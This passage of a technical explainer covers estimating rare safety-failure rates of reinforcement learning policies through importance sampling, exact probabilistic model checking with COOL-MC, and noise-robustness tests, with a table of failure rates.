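*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can occur even when the test produces more failures. In the terrace example, the designer sees about ten falls, where 1,000 ordinary trips would produce about one, yet the estimate is usually far too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where methods that gradually concentrate on failures could easily miss the third and give a biased estimate.

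A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of the test runs from normal conditions. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to keep the weights bounded. If half of the runs on the terrace used normal conditions, no fall could have a weight greater than 2.

The safeguard doesn't help if the engineer is wrong about normal conditions. In the van example, the calculation assumes normally distributed steering errors and gives 1 collision in 7,800 passes. If the errors instead follow a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, the true rate is about 1 in 350. Simulating more passes with normally distributed errors would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

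### Calculating the violation rate exactly

If the task has a known model with a finite number of states, probabilistic model checking can calculate the violation rate without sampling. The program starts from the first state, looks up the policy's action there, and adds every state that the action could lead to, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state. It then solves a set of equations

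x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

where x(s) is the probability of ever entering a forbidden state from s, and P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy. x is 1 in a forbidden state and 0 wherever the policy can never reach one.

In *COOL-MC*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) present a tool that does this for trained neural networks, using a model checker called Storm. They tested it on *Frozen Lake*, a grid with holes in the ice. The agent moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The trained policy had a 0.18 probability of falling into the water. Because the policy could reach only 14 states, building the model took a quarter of a second.

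Solving the standard four-by-four grid exactly shows that the policy had learned the task well. Any policy that keeps trying to reach the goal falls on at least 3 in 17 runs, which is also 0.18. A fall ends the run but carries no penalty, and adding one would not make the crossing safer. Without discounting, if reaching the goal earns 1 point and a fall loses more than about 4.7, the agent's best policy is to push against the top edge forever. A designer who wants fewer falls has to reduce the slipping or change the map.

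The policy should act in the check exactly as it will in use. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2024) checked a policy that chose its actions at random in a simplified version of the game *Crazy Climber*. The probability of a collision was 0 when they considered only the policy's most likely action in each state, but 1 when they included every action it might take. That check had no time limit, and over an unlimited time even a tiny risk can add up to a near certainty, so the designer should state how long a run lasts.

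The method is limited mainly by the number of states it can handle. Gross and colleagues tested an agent avoiding two moving obstacles on a square grid. Each of the three can be in any square, so the number of states grows with the sixth power of the grid's width. On a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, the tool could handle an 11-by-11 grid, with 1.8 million states, but not a 12-by-12 one, with 3.0 million. A larger computer could handle only slightly larger grids, since a 100-by-100 grid would have a trillion states. The method also requires discrete states and actions, and a policy without memory.

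The result is also only as accurate as the model. If the robot on the edge path slips twice as often as the model assumes, its real risk of a fall is about twice the calculated one. The designer can repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible slip rates.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to a simulated intensive-care task. It calculates the best outcome any policy could achieve, which gives an exact standard for judging learned treatment policies.

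### Recent tests with action noise

GS and colleagues tested fixed policies with noise in their actions, their observations, or both. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while staying within a safety budget. The table shows the share of runs that failed. The noise was normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the range of each action or observation. PPO and TRPO are standard learning algorithms, and the constrained versions adjust a multiplier to limit the safety cost.

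| Training method | No noise | Action noise | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 45.8% |
| PPO, constrained | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.6% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.6% |
| TRPO, constrained | 2.9% | 3.0% | 67.4% |

Action noise made almost no difference here. One likely reason is that independent errors at each step mostly cancel out over a run, so a steady drift could be more harmful. The result also depends on the task. For a four-legged walking robot, disturbances of up to 6 per cent of the action range raised the constrained TRPO policy's failure rate from 0.8 to 3.5 per cent. Almost all the extra failures were task failures, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of runs exceeded the safety budget.

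*EpiFlow* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a boat and two simulated walking robots. The experimenters added normally distributed noise of 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the largest allowed action, and ran each setting 100 times for each of five random seeds. Safety costs rose only slightly under small and moderate noise, while rewards fell more noticeably as the noise grew. Even if none of the 500 runs in a setting had a violation, that would only show that the violation rate was below about 0.6 per cent.

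In *SafeExplorer*, by contrast, the running robot was retrained at each noise level. At a noise standard deviation of 0.05, its average of 182 falls was well within the spread of the noise-free runs, and clear harm appeared only at 0.10. Testing only at 0.05 would have made the method seem to tolerate noise well.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses the same noise, 5 per cent of the action range, in training and testing. This measures how well agents learn when the noise stays the same, but it doesn't measure what happens if the noise changes. In the pendulum and Hopper tests, Massiani and colleagues trained agents without noise and tested them at several noise levels. To test a penalty for a machine whose noise may change, a designer needs to run both kinds of test at several penalty sizes.
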